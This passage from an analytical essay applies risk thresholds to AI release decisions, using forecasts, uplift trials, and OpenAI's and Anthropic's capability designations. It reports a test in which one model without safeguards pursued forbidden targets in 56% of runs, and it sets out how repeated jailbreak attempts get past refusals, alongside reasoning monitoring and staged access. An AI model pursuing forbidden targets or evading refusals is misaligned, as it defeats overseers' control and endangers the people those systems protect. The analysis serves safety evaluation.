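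Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The pooled analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight. But it does make very large effects on a typical task unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models. It is weak evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026.

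To use such a ratio in a release decision, an operator needs a quantitative risk model that also includes how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed without AI. If ten groups a year each had a 1% chance of success without AI, and the trial's ratio of 1.42 applied to them, AI would add an expected 0.042 successful attacks a year. The trial's interval would put the change between 0.026 fewer and 0.162 more. With 100 groups, the central estimate would rise to 0.42. Uncertainty about the number of attackers can therefore matter more than the uncertainty in the trial's result.

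#### Forecasts decades apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April–May 2026 survey in which the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. In April, by contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave two researchers' median dates for an "automated coder" as mid-2028 and mid-2030.

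Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different things. The institute's AGI has to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. An automated coder only has to be so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely, so the chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20% on these figures. By August, the AI Futures researchers had made clear that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

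Their simplest model shows which disagreements matter. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. One researcher estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Reaching 20 would take 44 months if the current uplift were 1.04, which he treats as close to a lower bound, and 13 months if it were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey.

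Even a huge disagreement about today's uplift shifts the date by less than three years. Forecasters whose dates differ by decades must disagree about whether the trend will continue, or about how much harder other occupations are than coding. More data on current uplift won't resolve either disagreement soon.

Recent expert forecasts were too high in one case and seem to have been too low in another. Before the laboratory trial, a group of experts and superforecasters expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks, far above the actual rates. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, but METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. An assessor therefore can't correct these forecasts by raising or lowering them all.

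### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for releasing models, defines a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

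On 7 August 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model. It moved Astra's riskier work into stricter isolation, paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning in every application where it acted as an agent.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" sets a probability threshold of zero, because no test can exclude a capability completely. A company that applied it to every decision would never release anything. It makes more sense as a low threshold for cheap precautions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. If computing costs $1 billion a year, monitoring would cost $0.2 billion. If it would also prevent half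 of a $100 billion harm, it would be worthwhile when the probability of that harm is above 0.2 / 50, or 0.4%. If a year's delay cost $10 billion and prevented all of the harm, its threshold would be 10%.

The evidence in August was also positive, unlike the silence in the lock example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI would see results like Astra's from 90% of Critical models and 20% of others, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A prior of 5% would rise to 19% and one of 50% to 82%, both above the threshold for delay. Only someone with a prior below about 0.1% would reject the monitoring. Under these assumptions, the August precautions were right on almost any view of Astra.

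By 1 September the dispute about capability was largely over. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. Astra had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI designated it as Critical, the company's first model at that level.

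The release decision then depended on a different probability, the chance that the safeguards would fail. OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough but didn't give a number. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate alone isn't enough to justify a release, because an attacker can try more than once. In ten independent attempts at Astra's rate, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. That figure doesn't describe the whole system, because real attempts aren't independent, and other filters and account checks come after a refusal fails.

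OpenAI also placed tempting but forbidden targets in a simulated test. Sol without its production safeguards went for them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Even with 100 Astra runs, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

OpenAI released Astra in stages from 3 September, starting with a limited set of organisations. Paying users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

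Restricting access function by function reduces the conflict between different risk thresholds. An ordinary user loses little without attack tools, so even a small risk of misuse justifies withholding them. A security team that could repair thousands of flaws loses much more by waiting, and OpenAI can check who the team's members are.

By November, OpenAI was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. The company can therefore set a different threshold at each stage, accepting a higher probability of dangerous capability in a sealed research environment than in a public product because less harm would follow.

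### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capabilities. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5.

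Anthropic seems to handle doubt differently from case to case. In 2025, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier threshold for weapons risk and applied the stricter safeguards, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). In 2026, it judged that the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in *Claude Fable 5*. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

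If Anthropic now applies the CB-2 rules only when a model has more likely than not crossed the threshold, it acts as if the burden of the extra safeguards were half as great as the harm they would prevent. That is hard to believe when the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands of people. But Anthropic may have put the probability far below 50%, or believed that its CB-1 protections already prevent most of the harm. If a 2% probability would justify safeguards where none existed, and existing protections stopped 95% of the harm, the probability needed to justify adding more would rise to 40%. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right unless the company publishes its probability and an estimate of how much harm the existing safeguards prevent.

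People can also disagree about what the tests show. Anthropic also judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that this judgement depends mostly on people who tried to get expert-level help from the model and found its strategy, ideas or technical guidance inadequate. This test did not find the capability, but its sensitivity depends on how skilled those people were and how long they tried. By the earlier formula, a 90% chance of noticing the capability if it were present would satisfy an assessor with a prior of 5% and a limit of 2%, but not one with the same limit and a prior of 50%.

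Anthropic often assesses less powerful models by comparing them with stronger ones. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 could not automate AI research to the level of concern because the model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This sensibly saves effort, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker ones. Conclusions that all depend on one judgement about Mythos 5 are therefore not independent evidence.

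The threshold can also change. CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new description sounds harder to meet, so an assessor could reasonably give it a lower probability even if the model hasn't changed. A model just below the new threshold may still do great harm, and the operator should account for that harm.

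### The cost of holding back alone

All of these limits depend on how much a developer loses by waiting, which includes falling behind rivals. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet set the threshold or specify how a developer would pass.

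In the lock example, suppose that half of the 100,000 euros the company loses by waiting would go to competitors who release similar agents. If those competitors all had to wait too, waiting would cost the company 50,000 euros, and the release limit would fall from 2% to 1%. With the 90% test, the break-even prior would drop from 17% to 9%. The two assessors would still disagree, but an assessor with a prior of 12% would now advise the company to wait.
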